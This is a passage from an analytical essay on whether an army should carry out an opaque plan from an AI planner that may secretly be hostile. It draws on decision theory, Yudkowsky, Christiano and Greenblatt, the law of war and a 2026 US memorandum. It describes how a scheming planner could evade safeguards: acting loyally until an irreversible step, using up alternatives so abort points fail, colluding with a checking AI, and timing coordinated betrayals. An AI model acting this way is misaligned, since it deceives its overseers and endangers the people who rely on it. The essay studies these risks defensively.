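Unlike the treatments in the medical model, the parts of the port's relief depend on one another. In the medical model, an AI that can influence the treatment of only 1 percent of patients can cause at most that 1 percent to be mistreated. The supply depot may be only one of a hundred sites in the plan, but losing it could stop the whole army. The staff also don't know how often plans like this one succeed, so they can't use a success rate to rule out the planner's worst lies. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment and repeated decisions for later work.

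### Cutting the loss more than the gain

In the 2026 revision of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang add a second safeguard by letting the designer fix how many patients in each group are treated, so the AI chooses only which ones. With this quota, the AI can no longer get the larger group treated instead of the smaller one. The hedge point disappears, and if the AI's information is unrestricted, the whole frontier is again a straight line.

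The designer can improve on that line by restricting the AI's information unevenly. In one example, 44 percent of patients would benefit from treatment, and the designer gives the worst case a weight of 62.5 percent. If the AI has unrestricted information and treats 44 percent of patients, the best case is 0.44, the worst is −0.44 and the weighted average is −0.11, so the designer would do better to exclude the AI.

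Now suppose the designer gives the AI only information that cannot identify any group in which fewer than a third would benefit, and lets it treat one patient in six. In the best case, everyone treated benefits and the payoff is 0.17. In the worst case, a third of them benefit and the payoff is −0.06. The weighted average is 0.03, so the AI is now worth using. The restrictions divide the possible loss by eight but the possible gain by less than three.

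The commander can look for similar restrictions, because which part of the plan the army leaves out matters more than how much. If a brigade stayed behind to guard the depot, the gain might fall from 10 to 8 and the loss from 100 to 50. The break-even probability would rise from 9.1 to 13.8 percent. If p were 8 percent, the restricted plan would be worth 3.4 units and the full plan 1.2.

The staff may not know how much the guard would reduce the gain, because they don't know why the plan calls for an empty depot, but they can work out how large a reduction would be acceptable. If p is 8 percent, halving the loss is worthwhile if it reduces the gain by less than 43 percent. If p is 5 percent, the reduction has to be less than 26 percent. These limits may be hard to meet, because restrictions also reduce what Herrmann and colleagues call reach, the source of most of the plan's promise.

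Fudenberg and Liang also work out which groups to entrust to the AI. In their example, the treatment helps 44 percent of patients aged 18 to 39, 70 percent of those aged 40 to 75, and 10 percent of older patients. As the designer gives more weight to the worst case, the AI loses control of the oldest group first, then the middle one, and the youngest last. The designer already knows that not treating the oldest patients is a fairly good rule, but has little idea whether to treat the youngest. An army could begin by giving the AI decisions on which its own officers are almost evenly divided, provided the stakes are similar.

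### Stages and abort points

Carrying out part of the plan first is more useful if the army learns something from it before going further. Suppose that the first stage exposes the army to a fraction f of the possible loss, and that the staff then have a chance q of discovering any subversion in time to stop. If a fraction d of the gain survives the split, staging is better than executing everything at once when

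q × p × (1 − f) × L > (1 − p) × (1 − d) × G

This is the rule for waiting with one more factor, 1 − f, because the army can no longer avoid the losses of the first stage. With f at 0.2, q at 0.5, d at 0.9 and p at 5 percent, the staged plan is worth 5.6 units, compared with 4.5 for executing at once and 5.1 for waiting five days. The staged plan remains better than executing at once unless splitting it reduces the gain by more than 21 percent.

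The commander can put less at risk by starting with the steps that can be reversed. The division should move first, since it can still march back after a day, and the missiles should come last, since the air force can't recover them once they're fired. Between these steps, the commander can set an abort point with a condition for continuing, which the staff write down beforehand and check without the planner's help. For example, the depot's guards might leave only if reconnaissance aircraft see the nearest enemy brigade withdraw by the second evening.

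Tewari cites a warning by Adner and Levinthal that a series of decisions isn't always an option in the economic sense. The decision-maker must have a credible right to stop, a limited loss up to that point, and a real choice when it comes. An abort point at the port could easily fail to offer a real choice. If the ships for the coast road have gone by the third day, the best alternative may be worth −40 instead of zero, which makes the break-even probability for continuing 45 percent. If evidence raised p to 30 percent, the commander should stop the plan on the first day but continue it on the third.

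A hostile planner could make the abort point useless by using up the alternatives early in the plan. To prevent this, the commander has to hold ships and troops ready for the coast road, which is a disadvantage of carrying out the plan in stages.

Staging faces two serious objections. First, a patient planner will behave well until the irreversible step, as Sobel's model of credibility predicts, so a successful first stage would leave p at 5 percent. The army would have given up a tenth of the gain and learned nothing, and the plan would be worth 3.6 units instead of 4.5. Second, Chen and colleagues rely on tests that an AI can't tell from real tasks, but this planner wrote the schedule and knows exactly when the missiles will launch.

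Early stages can still reveal honest mistakes. If one loyal plan in five fails and loses 10 units, and the staff catch half of these failures after the first stage, they save about 0.8 units on average, which is just enough to offset the loss from splitting the plan into stages. Ideally, the first stage is also useful on its own. A stage that brought food into the port would help the garrison even if the commander then stopped.

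The other objection is that splitting the plan may ruin it. A single division on the march could show the enemy where the attack will come, and half of the missiles may not be enough to close the junction. If the plan depends on surprise or mass, it could lose far more than 21 percent of its gain. The staff can't easily judge whether a plan they don't understand can be split safely. The planner's opinion is little help, because a hostile planner would say that every part was essential, just as a loyal planner with an indivisible plan would.

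The commander could instead set limits before asking for a plan, such as using only one division, keeping a guard on the depot and not firing long-range missiles before the fourth day. A loyal planner would then look for the best plan that works in stages, which would probably lose less than an existing plan the staff had cut into pieces. Even so, Tewari considers advice to "start small" incomplete unless it specifies whether the lessons carry over to the full-sized system. The army could learn a lot about the roads and the enemy's reactions from an operation with one division, but it would not learn anything about what the planner would do with three divisions.

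### Choosing by lot among ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting how unusual an AI's choices can be. Her *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by expected value and picks one at random from a top fraction set by its designers, such as the best tenth.

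The random choice limits the harm that the ranking fails to measure. A plan in the best tenth becomes ten times as likely as it was among ordinary plans, and no plan becomes more likely than that. The average hidden cost can therefore be at most ten times the ordinary level:

expected hidden cost ≤ ordinary hidden cost / fraction

If the AI picks a plan at random from the best hundredth, the expected harm is at most a hundred times the ordinary level. An AI that always picks the single best plan has no such limit, because all the hidden harm might be in that plan. *when to use quantilization*, an essay on Taylor's idea, adds that no other method guarantees a lower maximum for the same departure from ordinary behaviour.

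To see the trade-off, suppose the apparent values of the staff's ordinary plans are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 units, and these plans have an average hidden harm of 0.3.

| Chosen at random from | Average apparent gain over an ordinary plan | Maximum expected hidden cost | Guaranteed net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plans | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Best fifth | 4.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
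| Best tenth | 5.3 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Best hundredth | 8.0 | 30 | −22 |

Being more selective soon stops being worthwhile, because the limit on hidden cost rises much faster than the apparent gain.

An army could use this method even with a planner it distrusts. The staff would write fifty plans, the planner would pick the five it considered best, and an officer would draw one of the five by lot. If the planner were hostile and picked the five worst, the expected harm would be at most ten times that of a plan drawn from all fifty. This limit holds only if the staff write the plans and control the draw. The limit also weakens when the army repeats the method. If the army draws each of three successive stages from the planner's top tenth, a particular sequence can become a thousand times as likely as it would be if each stage were drawn from all the options. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers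 do badly in repeated games.

The method tends to exclude the plans that made the AI planner attractive. Grant's march on Vicksburg might still appear, since a human general thought of it. The opaque plan for the port would almost certainly not be among the fifty, because no officer would have written it. If the port plan had a one in a million chance of appearing among ordinary plans, a quantilizer selective enough to choose it reliably would allow up to a million times the hidden harm of an ordinary plan.

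Quantilizers are not always the right choice, even when people accept that sacrifice. *when to use quantilization* notes that if the hidden loss has a known maximum, one may as well pick the plan that looks best and accept the risk. If hidden effects can be enormously good as well as enormously bad, only copying ordinary behaviour offers any guarantee, because the tenth of plans a quantilizer chooses from may leave out those with the hidden benefits.

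### Fifty plans from one planner

An army that adopts an AI planner will carry out many of its plans, so a small risk in each plan can add up to a large one overall. If each of fifty plans had an independent 2 percent chance of subversion, the chance of at least one subversion would be 1 − 0.98^50, or 64 percent.

But the risks of plans from one planner aren't independent. If the planner has no hidden objective, it subverts none of the fifty plans, so the chance of at least one subversion can't exceed h, the chance that the planner has a hidden objective. If h is 10 percent and p, the chance that a given plan is subverted, averages 2 percent, then a hostile planner would subvert one plan in five. The army then has a 90 percent chance of no subversions and a 10 percent chance of about ten. The average is one, the same as if the risks were independent.

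This makes detection much more valuable. If the staff recognised the first betrayal and stopped using the planner, the average number of subverted plans would fall from one to about 0.1. They would lose this advantage if fifty headquarters used copies of the same planner on the same day, because all the copies could act before anyone had learned from the first betrayal. Staggering the operations would help, unless the copies waited for a day when many of them could act together.

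A patient planner also chooses which plan to subvert. Suppose that 49 of the plans could each lose 10 units if subverted and one could lose 500. The average loss is 19.8 units, so with an h of 10 percent, a staff using the average would expect to lose about 2 units from a single betrayal. But if a hostile planner would save its betrayal for the largest operation, the expected loss is 50 units. An army can therefore reduce its risk more by limiting how much can be lost in any one plan than by limiting how many plans the planner writes.

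### When any commander can say yes

The risk is greater when any one of several commanders can approve a plan. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want the common good and can each take an action alone. Their estimates of its value contain random errors, and the person with the highest estimate decides for everyone. If the action's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of those errors, a single person would take it 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one takes it is about 50 percent.

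In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was building a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and, by one account, set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Other scientists may have made the same discovery and kept silent, but one person's decision to speak was enough to start the project.

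For the opaque plan, suppose the true p is 12 percent, so executing it would lose 3.2 units on average. Each commander estimates p independently with a standard error of 3 percentage points, and executes if the estimate is below 9.1 percent. One commander would wrongly execute 17 percent of the time. If any of ten commanders could execute the plan, the chance that at least one would do so is 84 percent. A hostile planner could keep submitting its plan until one of them agreed. The US Navy's strategy of pushing decisions about risk to the lowest level would give such a planner more people to try.

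Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues show that one pessimist can then block an action worth taking, as a permanent member can on the United Nations Security Council. The table below compares the rules for five officers who make the same kind of estimate.

| Who decides | Chance of refusing a good plan (p = 5%) | Chance of executing a bad plan (p = 12%) |
|---|---|---|
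| One chosen officer | 9% | 17% |
| Any one may execute | Almost zero | 60% |
| Any one may veto | 36% | Almost zero |
| Majority vote | 0.6% | 3.5% |

A majority vote does well on both counts because it follows the middle estimate. If good and bad plans are equally common, a veto is better only when a bad plan's average loss is more than about ten times a good plan's average gain. Here the average loss is 3.2 units and the average gain is 4.5.

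Commanders who can't hold a vote can still allow for the problem. Bostrom and colleagues advise each person to ask what the action would be worth if everyone else's estimate were lower. In their example, true values and errors both have a standard deviation of one, and the true values average zero. A person acting alone should go ahead if the estimate is above zero, but each person should require an estimate above 0.54 in a group of two and above 1 in a group of four. The group can also agree to let one member decide. Almost any rule for choosing that person would do, such as height, but the group would then depend on that person's biases.

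Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this caution would always have been good for the world. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most people with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. But Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, which is a difficulty with the story of Vicksburg too.

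The figures for voting assume that the officers' errors are independent. If the officers have all read the same audit and heard the same briefing, their agreement means less, as it does between similar planners. They would do better to work from different evidence and write down their estimates before they meet.

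## Is expected value the right rule for such a decision?

The officers need a rule for turning their estimates into a decision, and so far that rule has been expected value. Critics object that nobody knows the probabilities, and that one enormous loss can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Others think the calculation is irrelevant, because no army should act on a plan it can't check, or because the law forbids doing so.

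### When the staff can give only a range

Suppose the staff can't defend any single figure for p and agree only that it lies between 1 and 15 percent. In the basic case, the opaque plan's expected value is 10 − 110p, which could be anywhere from +8.9 to −6.5.

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule for such cases, now called *maximin*, under which the commander picks the course whose worst result is least bad. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a version for ranges of probabilities, which compares the lowest expected value each course has anywhere in the range. That value is −6.5 for executing the plan and zero for refusing, so under this version the commander refuses.

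A commander who adopts this rule must ignore everything except the top of the range. If p might be 15 percent, the plan would have to gain at least 17.6 units instead of 10, even if every officer thought 1 percent far more likely. An enemy could stop a sound plan just by keeping the staff from ruling out a figure above 9.1 percent. Maximin does not always favour caution either. If an enemy reserve that nobody has located could reduce the coast road's value to −20, the same commander would carry out the opaque plan, however unlikely the reserve was.

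Leonard Savage, another statistician, suggested comparing regrets instead. The regret of a choice is how much worse it does than the best choice for the true value of p. If p is 15 percent, executing does 6.5 units worse than refusing. If p is 1 percent, refusing does 8.9 units worse than executing. Under *minimax regret*, the commander picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is executing.

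The simplest rule is to use the midpoint of the range, 8 percent. The plan is then worth 1.2 units, so the commander again executes. This might look like two rules against one, but minimax regret and the midpoint are the same rule in this case. When the range includes the break-even probability, executing has the smaller maximum regret if

110 × p(high) − 10 < 10 − 110 × p(low)

which rearranges to

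(p(low) + p(high)) / 2 < 10/110

The left side is the midpoint and the right side is the break-even probability.

Using the midpoint also requires a choice of scale that the evidence doesn't settle. If the range were 1 to 25 percent, the midpoint would be 13 percent and the plan would lose 4.3 units. But an officer who thinks in ratios could take 5 percent as the middle, because it is five times the bottom of the range and a fifth of the top. The plan would then gain 4.5 units.

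More strangely, minimax regret can reverse its ranking of two options when a third is added. Suppose the commander can also wait for the later sailing on the earlier terms, with an even chance of learning the truth and four-fifths of the gain remaining. If p is 15 percent, the best course is now to wait and execute only if the staff confirm that the plan is sound, which is worth 3.4 units. This raises the largest regret from executing at once from 6.5 to 9.9, while the largest regret from refusing stays at 8.9. Refusing now ranks above executing at once, although the payoffs of both are unchanged.

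To minimize maximum regret, the commander should wait rather than execute or refuse now. The smallest maximum regret, 4.1 units, comes from waiting five days and then executing unless the staff find something wrong. But a commander who follows this rule may not stick to that plan. If the five days pass without news, executing could turn out 8.2 units worse than refusing, and refusing only 6.9 units worse than executing, so under the same rule the commander should then refuse. A commander who foresees this should count on executing only after good news, which has a maximum regret of 4.9 units.

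| Rule | Execute or refuse tomorrow | With the later sailing available |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Refuse | Wait (worth at least 3.4) |
| Minimax regret | Execute | Wait (at most 4.9 worse than the best course) |
| Midpoint, p = 8% | Execute | Wait (worth 3.7) |

All three rules favour waiting, so at the port, whether ships can sail later matters more than which rule the commander prefers. This agreement depends on the staff's chance of learning the truth. If that chance were only one in ten, maximin would still favour waiting, but the other two rules would favour executing the plan at once.

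Nobody knows p, but the commander still has to estimate it. If the only choices are to execute or refuse, anyone who refuses is acting as if p were above 9.1 percent. The range for p is also an estimate, and its ends usually have the least evidence behind them. If the staff can't explain why the top is 15 percent rather than 30, a rule like maximin, which depends entirely on the top, is no more rigorous than one that uses an average. Maximin is easier to defend when the alternative really is safe and the army couldn't recover from the loss.

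### Averages and single gambles

Even a commander who knew p exactly might doubt that an average is the right guide to an operation that will happen once. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a reasonable person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes. In her theory, the chance of doing better than the worst outcome passes through a function that reflects the person's attitude to risk. If that function squares the chance, the opaque plan is worth

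−100 + (1 − p)² × 110

When p is 5 percent, this comes to −0.7, compared with an ordinary expected value of +4.5. The break-even probability falls from 9.1 to 4.7 percent, so the commander would refuse the plan using headquarters' own estimate of p.

This is a coherent way to be cautious, and it doesn't require exaggerating p or L. But it makes decisions depend on how people group the plans. A commander with this attitude would turn down ten such plans one at a time, yet accept all ten as a package if their risks were independent, since by the same formula the package is worth about 8.5. A general deciding on one port and a government deciding on ten operations could therefore disagree even with the same facts and attitude to risk. If one planner wrote all ten plans, the risks wouldn't be independent and the package would be less attractive.

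### When one enormous loss dominates

The economist Martin Weitzman raised a more radical difficulty in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal curve, extreme losses become improbable so quickly that they hardly affect the average. In a fat-tailed distribution, their probability falls slowly, and extreme losses can contribute more to the average than all the ordinary losses together. Weitzman showed that fat tails can come from ignorance alone. People with few observations don't know how variable something is, and once they allow for every degree of variability it might have, they must treat extreme results as much more likely. Under standard assumptions about attitudes to risk, there is then no limit to what a society should pay to reduce the danger, a result he called the dismal theorem.

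The same problem affects L. Suppose a subverted plan always loses at least 100 units, and the chance that it loses more than x is (100/x)^a. Extreme losses are more likely when a is smaller.

| a | Chance of losing more than 1,000 | Average loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 150 | 6.3% |
| 2 | 1% | 200 | 4.8% |
| 1.5 | 3.2% | 300 | 3.2% |
| 1.1 | 7.9% | 1,100 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 10% | Infinite | 0% |

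The commander has no data for choosing between these rows, because the army has never knowingly carried out a subverted plan. Even a few disasters from such plans would provide little evidence about the worst ones.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tail is fat enough and people treat the approach of total ruin as infinitely bad. A state can't lose more than everything it has, so its loss has a limit. Weitzman accepted that an analyst must set some limit, but stressed that the answer may then depend on where the analyst sets it.

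At the port, the break-even probability depends only weakly on the limit the staff set for counting losses. If a is 1 and they count every loss above 10,000 as 10,000, the average loss is 561 and the break-even probability is 1.8 percent. If they raise the limit a hundredfold, to a million, the break-even probability falls only to 1.0 percent. The fatness of the tail has more effect, and the army has some control over it. A planner that can send orders only to three divisions has fewer ways to cause a loss of a million than one connected to the nation's nuclear forces.

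Philosophers call a decision rule *fanatical* if a large enough prize or disaster always outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. Expected value is fanatical when values have no limit. If a subverted plan could do 100 million units of harm, a one in a million chance of subversion would be an expected loss of 100 units, enough to reject a plan that gained 10. The planner could exploit the same reasoning by warning that refusing its plan would leave a one in a million chance of national extinction.

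For a country at war, fanaticism can favour either executing the opaque plan or refusing it. Suppose the fall of the state counts as −1,000,000, and the staff think the opaque plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it and the understood plan a 2 in 10,000 chance. Executing the opaque plan is then better by 100 units, ten times what the relief of the port is worth. If the staff swapped the two figures, refusing would be better by the same amount. The decision would therefore depend on a difference in probability that no intelligence service could measure.

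One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some limit, such as the 1 in 10,000 that the naturalist Buffon suggested in the eighteenth century. But an army that ignored a 1 in 10,000 risk in each of 5,000 independent operations would have a 39 percent chance of at least one disaster, and a hostile planner could divide the harm into pieces small enough to ignore. Another remedy is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every way of avoiding fanaticism either sometimes requires giving up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or makes preferences inconsistent, so that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A isn't better than C.

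The commander's main problem involves a probability of 1 to 15 percent, which is not tiny, and surgeons and generals regularly act on such figures. The charge of fanaticism applies only when someone defends a choice by appealing to its least likely consequences. The staff can check for this by doing the calculation with and without those consequences.

### Is any such plan safe to execute?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people can't safely check any AI output powerful enough to be decisive. He is writing about a "pivotal act", something an advanced AI might do to save the world from other dangerous AI systems, but his reasoning also applies to war. An AI more capable than people considers options they would never think of, and its plan takes effect in a world nobody fully understands. If the plan achieves something people couldn't already do, it must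 rely on facts they don't have, so they don't know enough to trace its effects.

Yudkowsky compares this with showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. That person would not understand why the air came out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics that nobody knew then. He also thinks it is hopeless to have one very advanced AI check another. The AI that made a design could offer the checker a share of its gains in return for approving it. If planners could make such bargains, their agreement would be even weaker evidence for a plan than when they merely share a flaw.

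Even if Yudkowsky is right that no check can work, it doesn't follow that the commander should refuse. If no evidence can change p, a plan that starts with a p of 1 percent is still worth 8.9 units. The case for always refusing needs a second premise, that a very capable AI will probably have aims its makers didn't intend. Yudkowsky also argues for this premise, saying that training shapes what an AI does but gives no one a way to put a chosen goal inside it. His example is evolution, which selected people strictly for passing on their genes and produced people who use contraception. On his view p is high and the loss includes everyone alive, so expected value also favours refusing. He and a commander who puts p at 5 percent disagree mostly about h, the chance that the planner has a hidden objective.

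Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, answered Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity. But he calls Yudkowsky's claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in almost every field of research and development it is much easier to check a solution than to devise one. He presents this as practical experience and doesn't argue for it at length.

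The Air Force trials support Christiano up to a point, since officers could grade plans that crews struggled to devise. But the army can't repeatedly test a plan to relieve the port the way engineers can test a prototype. Checking is also harder when the planner may be hostile, because the staff would have to rule out every trap to approve the plan with confidence, while the planner needs only one. Christiano's reply is therefore a reason to think unverifiable plans will be rarer than Yudkowsky expects, but it offers little guidance on what to do with one, since checking has already failed.

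Christiano's objection to pivotal acts is more useful to an army. He thinks AI systems can greatly reduce the danger through many contributions, without any one of them being decisive. An army could likewise ask its planner for better supply schedules, warnings about weak points and improvements to the staff's own plans, and check each of them. It would give up the brilliant plan for the port but keep much of the planner's help.

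A commander who follows a flat ban on unverifiable plans can't be talked into one with an inflated forecast or a false deadline, whatever the value of p. But the ban gives up 8.9 units each time it stops a plan with a p of 1 percent, and far more when the understood plan is failing. It is also hard to keep, because a government facing defeat would be under great pressure to make an exception, and a hostile planner might wait for that moment.

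### Deferring to the weakest planner that will do

Ryan Greenblatt reaches a different conclusion about extreme time pressure in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), an essay about whether people should let AIs manage AI risk, including strategy and the design of later AI systems, when people can't check the work. Greenblatt thinks that if developers are in a great rush and can't get more time, deferring to AIs is probably the best strategy left. He doesn't argue for this claim, and he warns that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" and that having more time would be far better.

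When to defer to AIs depends on the alternatives, as it does in the break-even formula. Greenblatt even allows that, with too little time, it could make sense as a last resort to defer to AIs that are probably scheming. For that to apply to the commander, the plan the commander understands would have to be almost as bad as a subverted one. A starving port is not nearly that bad, unless its fall would end the state.

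Most of the essay assumes that someone has already dealt with scheming. Greenblatt guesses that AI systems have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks if people start them off well. That figure assumes the systems aren't working against the people who rely on them, so it can't serve as an estimate of 1 − p. Greenblatt's plan also relies on the first AIs to make later ones more trustworthy, so the first ones needn't be perfect. Nothing similar would correct an early mistake at the port, since relieving a siege doesn't improve the planner.

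Greenblatt's advice about which AI to choose does apply here. People should defer to systems that are only slightly more capable than the work requires, and probably no better in quality of thought than the best human experts. Such systems are less likely to scheme, easier to oversee and less able to seize power if they are disloyal. Waiting for a more powerful AI would save little time, because the months people need to prepare the handover would delay the work more than using the slower AI would.

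Suppose the army has two planners, and the possible loss from either one's plan is 100 units. The stronger planner offers a gain of 10 with a p of 8 percent, so its plan is worth 1.2 units. The weaker one offers a gain of 6 with a p of 3 percent, so its plan is worth 2.8. The stronger planner would have to offer a gain of more than about 11.8, nearly twice the weaker one's, for its plan to be the better choice. The staff would also be more likely to understand the weaker planner's work. The case for the weaker planner fails if the enemy's planner can defeat anything it proposes, because the gain of 6 would then disappear.

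Yudkowsky, Christiano and Greenblatt disagree about inputs to the expected-value calculation: how likely betrayal is, how much people can check and how bad the alternatives are. Lawyers object on different grounds, because some legal duties don't weaken when the expected gain rises.

### What the law of war requires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists the precautions an army must take when it attacks. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives, and must choose means and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible. They must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't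 military or that the harm would be excessive. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it, though many of the treaty's rules also bind states as customary law.

Most of the opaque plan falls outside this article. Moving two divisions away from the port and leaving the depot unguarded may be foolish, but neither is an attack. The article does apply to the missile strike on the rail junction. A rail junction is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. No intelligence officer thinks this junction matters, so nobody on the staff can say what the advantage would be, let alone compare it with the harm to people who live beside the tracks.

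The commander could answer that the advantage is the end of the siege. Several governments have declared that they judge the advantage from an attack as a whole, not from its separate parts. But the planner's forecast is the only evidence linking the junction to the siege. In the *Galić* case (2003), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. Lawyers could dispute whether it is reasonable to rely on a machine that has produced thirty plans, most of them successful. That reliance would be much harder to defend if the commander had also seen a credible warning that the planner was disloyal.

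These duties limit the calculation, because a larger gain doesn't excuse a failure to verify the target, but they don't remove uncertainty from it. Article 57 sets no percentage for how sure an attacker must be, and what is "feasible" depends partly on military circumstances. An army that can safely wait five days has more time to verify than one whose port will fall tomorrow. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith have pointed out a general problem with absolute prohibitions under risk. A prohibition that applies to any chance of the forbidden result rules out nearly everything, while one that applies only above a certain probability may permit each of several acts but forbid doing all of them.

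In practice, this does not rule out the whole plan at the port. The staff can give the junction to their own targeting officers, who may discover that ammunition passes through it at night. If they find no military use for it, the missiles must be removed from the plan, and the commander must decide whether the rest is still worth carrying out.

### Who answers for a plan nobody understood?

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, applies this to a commander who knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing or about to commit such crimes, and who failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits an AI planner poorly because the planner isn't a person who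 can commit a crime, and the soldiers who fire the missiles may honestly believe that the target is lawful.

The commander can also be directly guilty for their own decision. But the court can convict someone of launching an excessive attack only if they knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. If a hostile planner designed the strike to kill thousands and hid this from everyone, possibly no human knew. A criminal court might then have nobody to convict, though the state would still be responsible for what its forces did and might owe compensation.

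Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it is wrong to use an autonomous weapon if nobody can fairly be held responsible for what it does. The port differs from his case because a person approves the plan and other people carry it out. The commander can answer for the decision to rely on the planner, including what the staff checked and how much they put at risk. Doctors used general anaesthetics for generations without knowing exactly how they work, and they could justify this by the results in many patients, but the commander has no comparable results for this kind of operation.

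Soldiers also have a claim to an explanation. An army often sends people into danger without telling them why, but they can normally assume that someone above them knows. If the opaque plan sends a division away from the port and the division is destroyed, no officer could explain the purpose of its march. The commander could honestly explain only why trusting the planner had seemed better than taking the coast road.

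### The tests in current military doctrine

Armed forces already have procedures for deciding when a plan is too risky. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, which condenses the main US manual on planning, defines joint planning as working out how to use military means to reach objectives "within an acceptable level of risk", without specifying that level numerically. US planners screen each course of action with five tests.

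| Test | What the staff ask | Can the opaque plan pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable (or adequate) | Would it accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance? | Only on the planner's word |
| Feasible | Are there enough time, space and resources? | Yes, officers can check ships, fuel and timings |
| Acceptable | Does the advantage justify the cost and risk? | Only with estimates of p, G and L |
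| Distinguishable | Does it differ enough from the other options? | Easily |
| Complete | Does it cover the forces, tasks, supply and timing? | Yes, on paper |

A subverted plan would pass and fail the same tests. It can clearly pass the three on form and logistics, while the other two depend on what it would achieve. NATO planners have used a very similar list, although *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) replaced the alliance's previous planning doctrine in June.

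A US commander may approve a plan that fails one of the tests, such as suitability. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home* states that doctrine has been official advice since January 2019, and that "the judgment of the commander is paramount in all situations". Doctrine also assumes that staffs can correct an operation as it unfolds, but they can't do so with the missiles.

The Joint Chiefs' manual on risk, the *Joint Risk Analysis Methodology*, comes closer to the calculation for the port. It treats risk as the probability and consequence of harm to something valued, and it separates risk to the mission from risk to the force. Staffs grade probability and consequence in broad bands and combine them into an overall level, which a commander with the right authority decides whether to accept. The lowest probability band runs from zero to about 20 percent, so it includes every value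 of p from 1 to 15 percent, although the opaque plan's expected value falls from 8.9 units to −6.5 over that range. Such bands are reasonable for ordinary dangers that officers can't measure finely. For a subverted plan, where the loss is ten times the gain, they obscure differences in probability that should decide whether to carry it out.

### The 2026 standard for AI systems

Unlike these manuals, which deal with plans, the newest US rules deal with the systems that write them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) requires AI systems to be "designed to be" reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. This is weaker than requiring that systems be shown to have these qualities, and the definitions set no thresholds for meeting the standard.

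A *reliable* system performs as required under given conditions. Thirty mostly successful plans are some evidence that the planner is reliable for small operations. A *robust* system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some it was never intended for, and the relief of the port may be one of those. *Steerability* matters most for hidden objectives, because the White House defines it as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. A planner with a hidden objective fails this by definition, but an audit that can't find the objective would still pass it.

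The same memorandum requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially change a system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects an army from a supplier that withdraws its product during a war. But it also means that a developer who discovered a hidden objective in the AI planner would have to persuade the government before switching the planner off, perhaps while the operation was under way.

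Commentators disagree about the direction of the policy. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes the memorandum as part of a more cautious approach, whereas EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes it as removing safeguards. Both readings have some basis in the text, which includes provisions for faster adoption and requests for more testing.

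In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials separately assess the standard. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks that in practice a system must be secure, tested before use, monitored while it runs and "severable the moment it goes wrong". He adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the rhetoric suggests, and welcomes the emphasis on keeping human commanders accountable. But he doubts that everyone will trust this White House to carry it out.

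The memorandum's accountability clause makes commanders answerable for obligations such as protecting civil liberties and avoiding unlawful surveillance, but it doesn't mention the merits of a plan. The memorandum also orders an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but a planner that only advises people isn't a weapon. Standard methods for testing AI systems were due for internal review by early October, and the proposed test range depends on money from Congress.

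Good tests of this kind can help the commander estimate h, because they assess the planner, but even they would not measure s, the chance that a disloyal planner would choose to act in this operation. The five tests of doctrine don't measure s either, because they assess the plan's form.
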